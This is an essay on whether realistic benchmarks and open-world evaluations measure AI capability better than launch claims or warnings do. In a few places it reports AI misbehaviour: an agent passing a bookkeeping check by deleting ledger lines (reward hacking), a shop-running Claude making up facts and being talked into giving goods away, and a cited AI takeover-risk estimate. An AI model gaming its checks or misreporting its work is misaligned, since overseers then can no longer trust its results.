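# Do realistic benchmarks give a truer picture of AI capability than hype or fear?

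## The complaint that the AI debate lacks concrete tests

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and journalists, investors and legislators treat the scores as evidence of how far the technology has come. Many benchmarks resemble school exams, with self-contained questions and known answers. Others consist of work that people do for a living, such as fixing software bugs. Since 2025, a growing number of researchers have also given an AI system one long, messy job and studied closely what it did.

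People often complain that the public debate about AI relies on sales claims and frightening scenarios, with too little attention to realistic tests. They think the debate would improve if everyone had to say how AI systems perform on tasks as complicated as real work.

### Two claims that nobody can check

OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in every area. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

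The same month, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. When asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relays an NBC News report.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This is a start, but it doesn't specify whether "most" work means most hours, wages or job titles, whether the humans are average workers or very good ones, or whether a system still counts as highly autonomous if a person has to correct it twice a day. Brockman didn't clarify any of this. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring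 AGI, he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack passage quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). In fairness, the launch materials contain no formal claim to AGI. The term was also loosely defined before Astra. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) traces how it first covered anything a human can do, including making coffee, then narrowed to computer tasks as robotics lagged, and then to the "economically valuable" ones among those. With several definitions available, people can choose the one that lets them announce AGI when they want to.

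Hinton gave a date of sorts, but he did not say what happens when the year is up. If Congress passes no law and autumn 2027 goes by quietly, he could consistently say that the chance to act has gone and the harm is still coming. If Congress passes a law and nothing bad follows, he can credit the law. It is therefore hard to think of an outcome that would count against him. His warning may still be sensible, since a doctor who tells a smoker to quit soon is no more precise. But the doctor's advice is based on mortality tables, and the people who complain about the AI debate want similar evidence.

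Neither man specified the task, the standard of work, or how much human help the machine would have, and only Hinton came close to giving a date. A claim that included all four details could be proved wrong. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2027, an AI system given a small charity's bank statements and receipts will produce a year's accounts that an auditor accepts, with nobody answering its questions along the way.

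More careful wording helps the alarmed side too, up to a point. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military, as Wells (2026) records in *Driverless*. A week later he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he also said any figure of this kind expresses a subjective opinion, and that he cited a benchmark of freelance jobs on which, by his account, AI systems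 had gone from under 2% to about 40% in a year. Christiano has named an event, a date and the odds, but his forecast is still hard to check because a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against a 10% risk. The freelance benchmark supports one of his premises, that progress is fast, but it doesn't show that fast progress would lead to a takeover.

### What a benchmark consists of

Suppose somebody wants to turn the charity's bookkeeping into a benchmark.

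A task consists of an instruction and a set of files. The instruction might be to match every payment in the March bank statement to a receipt, correct the ledger, and list the payments that have no receipt. The files would then be a 212-line statement, a folder of scanned receipts and a ledger containing mistakes. The benchmark's maker has already done the job by hand and knows that nine payments lack a receipt. A full benchmark might contain a hundred such jobs from different organisations.

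The environment is where the AI system works, usually a sandbox, a computer sealed off from the outside world. This one has a spreadsheet program but no e-mail or web browser. Sealing it keeps conditions the same for every system and prevents any of them from looking up the answers. It also leaves out part of the job, because a human bookkeeper who found an odd payment would call the treasurer, and the AI system can't.

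A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness (also called a "scaffold") to act. The harness passes the instruction to the model, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, keeps notes when the record grows too long, and ends the run at a set limit, such as three hours or twenty dollars. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is called an agent.

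Newcomers tend to underrate how much the harness affects a benchmark score. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. According to Business Standard, the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after each move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms, while the other harness let Astra keep it. The lower score is better for comparing companies, and the higher one shows more of what Astra can do when its maker chooses the conditions. Neither settles Brockman's claim. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, itself said that closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

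The test also needs a scorer. For the charity's books, a short program could compare the corrected balance and the list of nine payments with the maker's own. This costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, but it is crude, because an agent that finds eight of the nine payments fails just like one that did nothing. Worse, if the program checks only the balance, an agent can pass by deleting lines until the sums agree. A human bookkeeper would catch that, but would have to be paid by the hour. A second language model could do the marking more cheaply, though it will make errors of its own.

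If the agent passes 61 of the hundred jobs, the reported score is 61%, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the other 39 runs failed because of bad bookkeeping or because scanned receipts would not open. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores in general mix ability with accidents of the set-up, because an agent that can do a task may still fail when it meets a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it may query a website. The score also doesn't show whether the agent had one try at each job or five, or what each try cost. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained to Science News that many developers publish a single accuracy value for each benchmark without breaking down which kinds of question their model got wrong.

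### Five levels of test

Tests differ in how much of the real job they include. Kapoor and colleagues arrange them in a gradient of five levels, and Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues give examples of each in the essay version, which has the same title.

The simplest tests are question-and-answer sets such as MMLU and GPQA, often in multiple-choice form. In bookkeeping, a question might be which of four accounts a refunded deposit belongs in. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, and the questions can cover every university subject, so these tests give a quick picture of what a model knows. But people rarely use AI systems to answer multiple-choice questions. David Rein, of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, told Science News that even passing the bar exam guarantees little about expert work in messy conditions, though he accepted that such scores are reasonable for comparing models.

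Open-ended chat benchmarks, such as WildBench and Arena-Hard-Auto, ask for answers in prose. For example, a model might have to explain to a charity's treasurer why the ledger and the bank statement disagree. Its answer can be partly right, or right but badly explained, so these benchmarks capture more than multiple-choice tests do. However, the exchange is short, often a single question and reply, and the model never has to see a piece of work through to the end.

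Outcome-only agent benchmarks require the agent to do the job and grade only the result. SWE-bench, the best known, uses real faults from open-source software projects, while WebArena sets tasks on websites. The charity's March accounts, described above, would also fall here. These benchmarks don't show how the agent got its result, so the agent that deleted the awkward lines may pass. A passing result may also be less useful than it looks, since Kapoor and colleagues note that the software's maintainers would not accept most of the SWE-bench solutions that pass.

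The fourth level adds log analysis. A log is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, and somebody who reads it will probably notice the deleted lines. Researchers call getting the score without doing the task "reward hacking". METR's tests of how long a task AI systems can complete belong here, as does the transcript analysis at the UK's AI Security Institute. Reading logs takes labour, and the tasks are still predefined and run in a sandbox. When a log reveals a flaw in the test itself, the test's developers can do little except publish a corrected edition, which can take months.

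Open-world evaluations are at the far end. Here the agent would get the charity's actual books, an e-mail account and a treasurer who answers on Thursdays, and an accountant would review everything it did. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs did a real test of this kind by having Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version lost money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. A later version made a profit each week until Wall Street Journal journalists talked it into giving its goods away, a detail that an average score would not have shown.

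An evaluator at this level can also step in when a CAPTCHA blocks the agent, and can spend thousands of dollars on one attempt. This brings out the best an agent can do, which gives early warning of abilities that may soon be common. But nobody can repeat the run exactly, and two runs by one agent may differ more than two agents do, so the method cannot rank models. Judging the result takes an expert, and logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), too many for anyone to read in full. If a human helped, readers will disagree about how much credit the agent deserves. A single success may also be luck, so it shows that the task is feasible but is weak evidence about a typical attempt.

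Kapoor and colleagues, who run open-world evaluations under the name CRUX, present them as a complement to benchmarks and acknowledge that the boundaries are blurry. GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, is hard to classify. Human experts grade it in the original design, which puts it close to an open-world evaluation, but a popular variant uses a language model as the grader and works much like an outcome-only benchmark. "Realistic tests" is a useful term for the demanding end of the gradient. It covers open-world evaluations and grounded benchmarks, meaning benchmarks whose tasks come from, or closely follow, work that people do.

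### Why scores go stale

Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at building programs that exploit security flaws, according to Business Standard. A better model could score no higher, so ExploitBench can no longer be used to measure progress at the frontier or how far Astra's skill exceeds the test's limit. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, whether word for word or in close paraphrase. It makes a score look like evidence of skill when part of it comes from memorization. A milder form, which is harder to rule out, is training a model on tasks very similar to the test's without using the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues think this is hard to avoid, since any task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise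 enough to train on. They point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform. Outsiders can seldom tell how much of a score to discount. When OpenAI's o3 model solved over a quarter of the very hard problems in FrontierMath, Science News reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the problems while developing o3. This access does not prove that the problems influenced the model, but it makes it harder to be confident that they did not.

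### Three positions and where they part

One position is that people should check claims about AI against realistic tests, because a system's success or failure at real work tells them more than exam scores, launch speeches or scenarios do. A rival position is that success at a task, however realistic, shows that a system can do that task but shows little about its general capability. Specialists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Another rival position accepts that tests may describe today's systems well but denies that they can settle worries about later systems, which may have capabilities that present ones lack.

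These positions differ on five points, and there is at least some evidence on each. The first is whether an AI system's success on one very large engineering project helps predict how it will do on the next. The second is whether high scores predict work that somebody can use. The third is whether realistic tests agree with one another, or whether a system can look competent on one set of paid jobs and hopeless on another. The fourth is whether such tests have settled any particular fears about AI by showing that a dreaded ability is present or absent. The fifth is whether people exaggerate less once results are public, or go on as before and quote the results that suit them.

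## The case for testing AI claims on real work

The argument for realistic tests begins with the problem that people who make claims as loose as Brockman's and Hinton's never have to retract them. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this complaint about the term AGI in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He thinks a reasonable definition is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Businesses that talk of reaching AGI within a few quarters usually rely on a much less demanding definition, he writes, while the public still pictures a machine that can do most or all knowledge work. He has seen high-school students avoid whole fields of study because they expect AGI to make those fields pointless.

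In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims made for language models, predicted that Anthropic's Mythos model would probably score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online freelance projects. He was trying to calm people down, though a low score may not be a good reason for calm. But anyone who thought him complacent could bet against his prediction and check the result later.

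A real task also comes with a standard of success. Anson Ho, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, gave AI agents three jobs from his own working week, including turning a published economic model with about 40 parameters into an interactive web page. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, built a working site that looked good at first, but that many of its predictions differed vastly from those of the official simulation. The site would have impressed someone who saw only a one-minute demonstration. But anyone who compared the two sets of numbers, whether an AI enthusiast or a sceptic, would have had to agree that an economist who needed those numbers could not have used it.

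### What the bar exam leaves out

Exams also have a standard of success, but *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a reason to prefer tests on real work. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows "remarkably little about AI's ability to practice law", because the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and too little to practical skills that are hard to measure in a standardized format on a computer.

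An exam question contains all the facts the candidate needs, and those facts don't change. Suppose instead that a tenant asks a lawyer for help against her landlord. She forgets to mention a text message in which she agreed to move out, and halfway through the case she decides she would rather settle. Meanwhile, the landlord's lawyer is looking for the text message. Her lawyer could know every rule of tenancy law and still lose the case by failing to ask her the right question in the first week.

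Narayanan and Kapoor use the bar exam to illustrate a wider distinction between methods, meaning what AI models can do, and applications, meaning the products people use. They accept that benchmarks measure progress in methods, but they object that people read the scores as progress in applications, and they blame this confusion for much of the hype about imminent economic transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan divides the path from methods to applications into stages, and a benchmark of models covers only the beginning. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is an innovation. Diffusion follows, as some people start making simple apps with the editor and, later, everyone changes their habits to suit.

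The distinction also limits, to some extent, what realistic tests can show. An agent might handle the tenant's case well without much changing what tenants pay for legal help. In a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discuss a report, co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that the structure of the legal profession will keep AI from cutting legal costs dramatically any time soon, however capable the technology. Realistic tests are better evidence than the bar exam of whether AI can do legal work, but forecasting legal fees requires much more evidence of other kinds.

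### Who stands to be embarrassed

If AI's promoters and critics accept the task and the standard beforehand, the result can count against either side. Overlooking nine missing receipts would undermine a salesman's claim that his agent replaces a bookkeeper, while closing the year's accounts would undermine a critic's claim that agents are toys. Narayanan and Kapoor want to correct both camps. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them setting their view against "both utopian and dystopian visions", which they think tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

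One genuine success, however, refutes the claim that AI cannot do a job, while one failure does not refute the claim that it can, because a better harness or a bigger budget might have made the difference. To refute a sweeping claim, such as that AI can do almost any office job, a tester needs failures on many jobs, under conditions that gave the agent a fair chance. A single long trial is therefore most useful for showing that people underrate AI, and showing that they overrate it usually takes a broad set of tasks.

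### Ng's call centre and the exam for agents

Ng proposes a new version of the Turing test. In Alan Turing's original, a computer passes if a judge who chats with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Ng points out that when the Loebner Prize competition ran this test, programs needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. His "Turing-AGI Test" gives the candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

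The secrecy matters because most benchmarks fix their questions in advance, and developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. The callers and the feedback also make the system deal with other people and changing demands, which the bar exam doesn't. The test is weaker as a measure of generality, because Ng defines AGI by *any* intellectual task and a judge can set only a few. A system that passes as a call-centre operator has shown only that it can do that job. Ng doesn't specify how many judges or jobs would be enough, and a judge who wanted the system to fail could choose a job to suit. Still, failing at an ordinary office job would embarrass anyone who had just announced AGI.

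Ng says it would be a good thing if every AI system fell short. He fears that exaggerated expectations will create an investment bubble and then a collapse in funding, as happened in earlier "AI winters", so he wants to reduce the hype to protect funding. In his letter, he discusses AI's boosters but doesn't address people who are frightened of AI.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led from the University of California, Berkeley, addresses the more specific forecast that AI agents will outperform humans at almost all jobs by 2026 to 2027. Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to the benchmark, describes testing this claim as its purpose in the launch page *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). The best agent passed about a quarter of the tasks in the first results, which Snorkel AI calls a "reality check". But those results only cover what agents could do in June 2026, and agents could still score much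 higher in the year and a half that remained before the forecast's deadline. Snorkel AI adds that the benchmark tracks task completion and does not directly forecast the labour market.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks for *Agents' Last Exam* with more than 250 industry experts. Each task is based on a project that a professional has already finished, and uses the software of that profession. It must be a whole piece of work. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah into footage of a race is acceptable because the agent must track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours. A program must also be able to check the result. "Design an RPG game with monsters" would not qualify, but a request to rebuild an existing game would, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

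This last rule removes some of what made the tenant's case hard. An expert committee checks that each task supplies sufficient context before including it, so it would presumably send back a task that depended on a fact the client forgot to mention. Sun and colleagues say that existing benchmarks often sacrifice one of realism, breadth or verifiability. They seem to have given up a little realism in their own benchmark to get breadth and verifiability.

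They also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about why high scores have not yet transformed the economy. Sun and colleagues consider the gap "largely an evaluation problem". They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so a benchmark of valuable work should steer developers towards such work, and industry can adopt agents once they pass it. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, products and institutions would still take time to catch up. Developers might also train agents to pass the benchmark without acquiring the skills it is meant to test. Sun and colleagues guard against this by publishing only 150 of their 1,490 task instances, which makes memorization harder but does not stop anyone from training on similar tasks. Developers had an incentive to do so a month after the launch, when OpenAI made the benchmark its main outside evaluation in announcing GPT-5.6, according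 to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

Anyone who wants to test AI on real work must choose whose work to test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds systematic mismatches between where agent development concentrates and where people work and economic value lies. Sun and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared 16 earlier benchmarks with their own list of 55 fields. Thirteen of those fields were missing from all 16 benchmarks. Someone who knows only the popular benchmarks may therefore know a lot about AI's skill at programming but very little about how it does in other fields.

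The choice of tasks can also reflect a view of what AI is for. *JobBench* (2026) objects that benchmarks chosen by economic value tell "a replacement story", because they test which paid work an agent can now produce alone. It instead covers 35 occupations where the average willingness to have duties automated is high. Both approaches use real work, but an agent might do well on the duties people want to hand over and badly on the most expensive ones, or the reverse.

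### A failed chore and the end of the world

A Fortune column, *Forget the Turing Test. AI needs to pass the Summer Camp Test* (2024), shows how the argument can go wrong. In it, Pham, a computer scientist who works for Mozilla and Workday, describes signing her three children up for summer camp. She needs programmes that fit the dates and the budget, she wants to know where the children's friends are going, and one website has just kept her in a digital queue for 47 minutes. She says no AI assistant on the market can take this over, and concludes that "AI isn't about to take over the world; it can't even solve summer camp."

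Booking a camp is a good test because it involves missing information and other people's plans. Pham also says what would change her mind, suggesting that people start worrying when AI passes the test. But her column doesn't report any assistant trying to book a camp and failing. It gives only her judgement that none could and a similar lament from a Google executive.

Her conclusion would be weak even if it were based on a failed attempt. People tend to acquire abilities in a familiar order, so a child who cannot do long division will not be doing calculus. AI abilities don't follow that order, and a chatbot that cannot keep its place in a queue may still find a security flaw that a professional missed. Part of the difficulty with camp registration is also getting access to websites, which has little to do with intelligence.

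The date also matters, because people who worried about an AI takeover were never worried about the assistants of February 2024. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that a forecast needs more than an extrapolation from current abilities and has to consider what makes a task fundamentally difficult. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* mentions a "rich recent history" of confident predictions that AI would not do something for a long time, followed almost at once by AI doing it. Its writer expected AGI to take decades, so one needn't be an alarmist to distrust such predictions.

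If an agent booked three children into camp tomorrow, car pool included, hardly anyone would think an AI takeover had become more likely. But if passing Pham's test wouldn't change the probability of a takeover, failing it can't either, because the probability before the test is an average of the probabilities after each outcome. Her test therefore provides evidence about AI assistants but almost no evidence about doomsday. To bear on that fear, a test would have to involve some ability that a takeover requires.

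### CRUX

Narayanan and Kapoor started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Kapoor and colleagues report that the 17 researchers who launched it come from universities, government, civil society and industry, and have differing expectations about the future of AI. The group plans a new open-world evaluation every month or two. In the first, an agent built a simple app and took it through Apple's review into the App Store. The researchers also surveyed earlier open-world evaluations and found that nearly all lacked at least one basic thing, such as a clear statement of what they were measuring or a record of when humans had helped.

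Five criteria mark out an open-world evaluation.

- Openness: the agent works with live services and real people instead of in a sandbox.
- Complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks. Closing the charity's accounts for the year would probably count, and matching one month's receipts would not.
- Number of tasks: there is only one, or a handful, so that evaluators can look closely at each.
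- Human intervention: people may step in when something irrelevant to the ability under test blocks the agent.
- Method of evaluation: the verdict rests mainly on a close reading of the logs, where a benchmark would report an average.

No single criterion decides which tests qualify. Kapoor and colleagues include Claude Plays Pokemon, a livestream of Anthropic's model playing a video game, even though the model played in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people judged by watching what the model did.

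They want such evaluations because they think benchmarks both overstate and understate what AI can do. Training on similar tasks makes agents look better than they are, they say, and scoring can reward the wrong behavior. On a multiple-choice medical test, a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know", although a doctor would be safer with the second. Benchmarks also fail to capture consistency. In a separate study, several members of the group found that agents' reliability had improved far more slowly than their average accuracy.

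Benchmarks make agents look worse than they are, partly because long tasks are expensive to run. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A benchmark of a hundred tasks on that scale would cost $2 million for every model tested, so designers keep tasks short and budgets small, and the results don't show what an agent could do with more. An average success rate is also the wrong measure for some purposes. If an agent succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, a charity could not trust it with bookkeeping, but a spammer who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰) and may lose very little from the failures. People preparing for the spammer mainly need to know whether the agent can do the task at all.

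CRUX claims to give early warning of new AI abilities. Society adopts new technology slowly, so institutions that hear about an ability early have time to prepare before it becomes cheap and common. The group told Apple about its App Store result four weeks before publishing it, so that Apple could prepare for a flood of agent-written submissions. But it is a forecast that an ability shown to be possible will soon be common, and a single success cannot show how soon. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar or over many attempts wherever that is affordable, which would help distinguish a cheap, repeatable ability from a lucky run.

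Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations mostly give up the shared target that benchmarks provide. They quote the statistician David Donoho, who called benchmarking the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success because it gives researchers everywhere the same target. In open-world evaluations, runs are hard to repeat, models are hard to rank, and two groups that set what sounds like the same task may get results that cannot be compared.

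The criteria for success can also be unclear. When part of the agent's software crashed during the App Store run, the researchers counted this as an infrastructure fault, which they admit was a judgement call. A stricter evaluator could have counted it against the agent. Readers may also disagree about what a success was meant to show. The compiler impressed people who wanted to know whether agents can work productively for days, but disappointed those who wanted a usable compiler. Kapoor and colleagues think the experimenters could have avoided much of this disagreement by saying beforehand which ability they were measuring.

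Giving agents web access creates a problem that sealed benchmarks avoid. An agent may solve a hard task through its own skill or by finding a solution somebody has posted, and more solutions are posted every year. If an agent fails a task in 2026 and its successor completes it in 2027, part of the improvement may come from what people wrote about the task in between.

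## The case that no single task measures general capability

Suppose an agent closes a charity's accounts for the year and the auditor accepts them. The treasurer knows that the agent did this job. She would like to conclude that it could also do next year's accounts, or another charity's, and the agent's maker would like her to believe it could run the whole office. Both conclusions go beyond the evidence, and the one about the office goes much further.

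The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the things she is moving between stimuli, tasks and constructs. A stimulus is a single input, such as one multiplication problem. A task is a general way of turning inputs into outputs, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. A construct is an abstract ability, such as the ability to do mathematics, that a researcher wants to know about but can observe only through tasks. This year's accounts are a stimulus, closing a small charity's accounts is a task, and the ability to do office work is a construct, as is general capability, which is the widest construct.

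### Two steps that can fail

An agent that completes one job may fail at others of the same kind if it succeeded for a reason that won't recur. It may have been lucky, or it may have seen the same task in training. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a model without the general skill may still answer a question it has never seen, because it has seen enough similar ones to piece together an answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval".

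Models can also score well by using shortcuts. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* mentions a 2018 neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler, and the network was partly detecting rulers. It would have kept scoring well on photographs collected the same way, but a patient who photographed her own mole at home, without a ruler, might have been falsely reassured. The essay also describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In a problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, the added detail was that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Every model did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

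Being able to do one kind of job does not show that an AI system is generally capable if that skill does not bring others with it. A chatbot that finds security flaws may still lose its place in a website's queue, and Mitchell calls such uneven abilities "jagged". Exams written for people also rely on assumptions that do not hold for machines, for example that the candidate has not memorized large parts of the internet. This is another reason to distrust GPT-4's bar exam result.

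Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, make the same objection to an exam of 2,500 expert-level questions. OpenAI's o1 model scored 8% when the exam appeared in early 2025, and a Google model had reached 38.3% by January 2026. Riemer and Peter conclude that models had become better at the kinds of question the exam contains but had come no closer to human intelligence. The exam's creators partly agree, writing that a high score alone would not suggest AGI.

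### What one success is worth

Two invented examples show how much depends on things that a single trial doesn't reveal.

In the first illustration, an agent has tried to close one set of accounts and succeeded. The treasurer wants to know what success rate she can expect on similar accounts. The standard "exact" method rules out only the rates that would make this result too unlikely. An agent with a true success rate below 2.5% would succeed on a single attempt less than one time in 40, so the method rules out those rates. It can't rule out any high rate, because an agent that never fails would also have succeeded. The 95% interval is therefore 2.5% to 100%. To push the bottom of the interval above 80%, the agent would need 17 successes in 17 attempts, on accounts that fairly represent the ones the treasurer cares about.

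The second illustration is about general capability. Suppose the treasurer thinks her agent is equally likely to be broadly able or narrow, with little skill beyond this sort of job. A broadly able agent would succeed 90% of the time. If narrow agents succeed 60% of the time, 100 agents of each type would produce 90 successes by broad agents and 60 by narrow ones, so a success raises the probability that her agent is broad from 50% to 60%. If narrow agents succeed only 10% of the time, they would produce just 10 successes, and the probability rises to 90%.

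The task could be equally realistic in both cases. The difference is how often a system without general ability would pass, which can't be determined from the task's realism or difficulty. Developers can also raise that rate over time, because each round of training on similar tasks makes it easier for a narrow agent to pass. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who initially gave the agent a 10% chance of having general ability would end at 50% in the favourable case and 14% in the other, so two people with different starting odds can reason correctly from the same success and still disagree about the agent.

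A failure also lowers the treasurer's probability that the agent is broad. If narrow agents succeed 10% of the time and broad agents nearly always succeed, the probability falls from 50% to 10%. But if a poor harness or a CAPTCHA would stop half of the broad agents, it falls only to about 36%.

How much a single result shows also depends on the claim. One success is enough to refute "AI cannot close a charity's accounts". A failure today does not refute "AI will soon close a charity's accounts", because that claim is about later systems. For "AI can do most bookkeeping", a single result is weak evidence either way, and testing the claim would require a large, representative sample of bookkeeping jobs.

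### The review of 445 benchmarks

A large benchmark reduces the effect of luck, but its size doesn't show what its tasks measure. This is the question of construct validity, which psychologists first asked about tests of traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. When construct validity is low, a high score might come from something else, such as skill at putting answers in the required format.

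Bean and colleagues examined how seriously benchmark makers take this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence its makers gave for their conclusions.

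Almost every paper had a weakness. More than a fifth did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only tasks invented for the benchmark. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real lead from noise. Just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

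Many benchmark makers also took their questions from convenient sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, avoid testing other abilities, and choose tasks that represent the whole range. They should admit the limits of any data they reuse, check for contamination, compare models with proper statistics, and study the errors. Finally, they should explain why the test measures what they claim. Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics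 but want more clarity when people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

The review omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and most papers had only one main reviewer. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also relies on what makers wrote about their benchmarks, and a paper that never mentions validity may still describe a good test. Bean and colleagues therefore show that makers have often done little to justify broad conclusions, but they don't show that those conclusions are false.

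### A museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that better design cannot fix benchmarks of "general" ability at vision or language. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. One room is for carrots, another is for things you find on a wall, and the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. In their view, these benchmarks resemble the museum because they are finite and rather arbitrary collections whose names imply that they cover everything.

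One of their cases is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. A leader of the project called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its makers took the categories almost unchanged from WordNet, an English word database that other researchers had built for a different purpose. A check of the 2011 version found that 45% of the photographs came from the United States and 1% from China.

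Another case is GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, collected about 30 proposals, and narrowed them to eight or nine tasks, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing. The result shows whether a model can handle those tasks, but they do not systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires. Still, in January 2021, Microsoft called its model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

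The museum comparison goes slightly too far. A benchmark could in principle represent a field without containing all of it, just as a poll of a thousand people can estimate a country's opinions. But a pollster can draw names at random from something close to a full list of the population. Nobody has a list of everything that language understanding involves, so GLUE's tasks could not be chosen that way.

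Realistic tests have an advantage here because researchers can list the projects on a freelancing website, or the occupations in a government register, and take a fair sample. The result would be evidence about that website or those occupations. Raji and colleagues similarly want benchmarks to evaluate concrete tasks with a clear scope. For broader questions they suggest other methods, such as audits, studying a system's errors, and removing its components one at a time to see what each contributes.

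Even a fair sample can produce a misleading average. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy at classifying irises might satisfy a botanist, but that anyone sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones would want 99% or more. A model that averaged 90% across the two tasks could classify every iris correctly and still get one mushroom in five wrong.

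### Clever Hans and the missing control experiment

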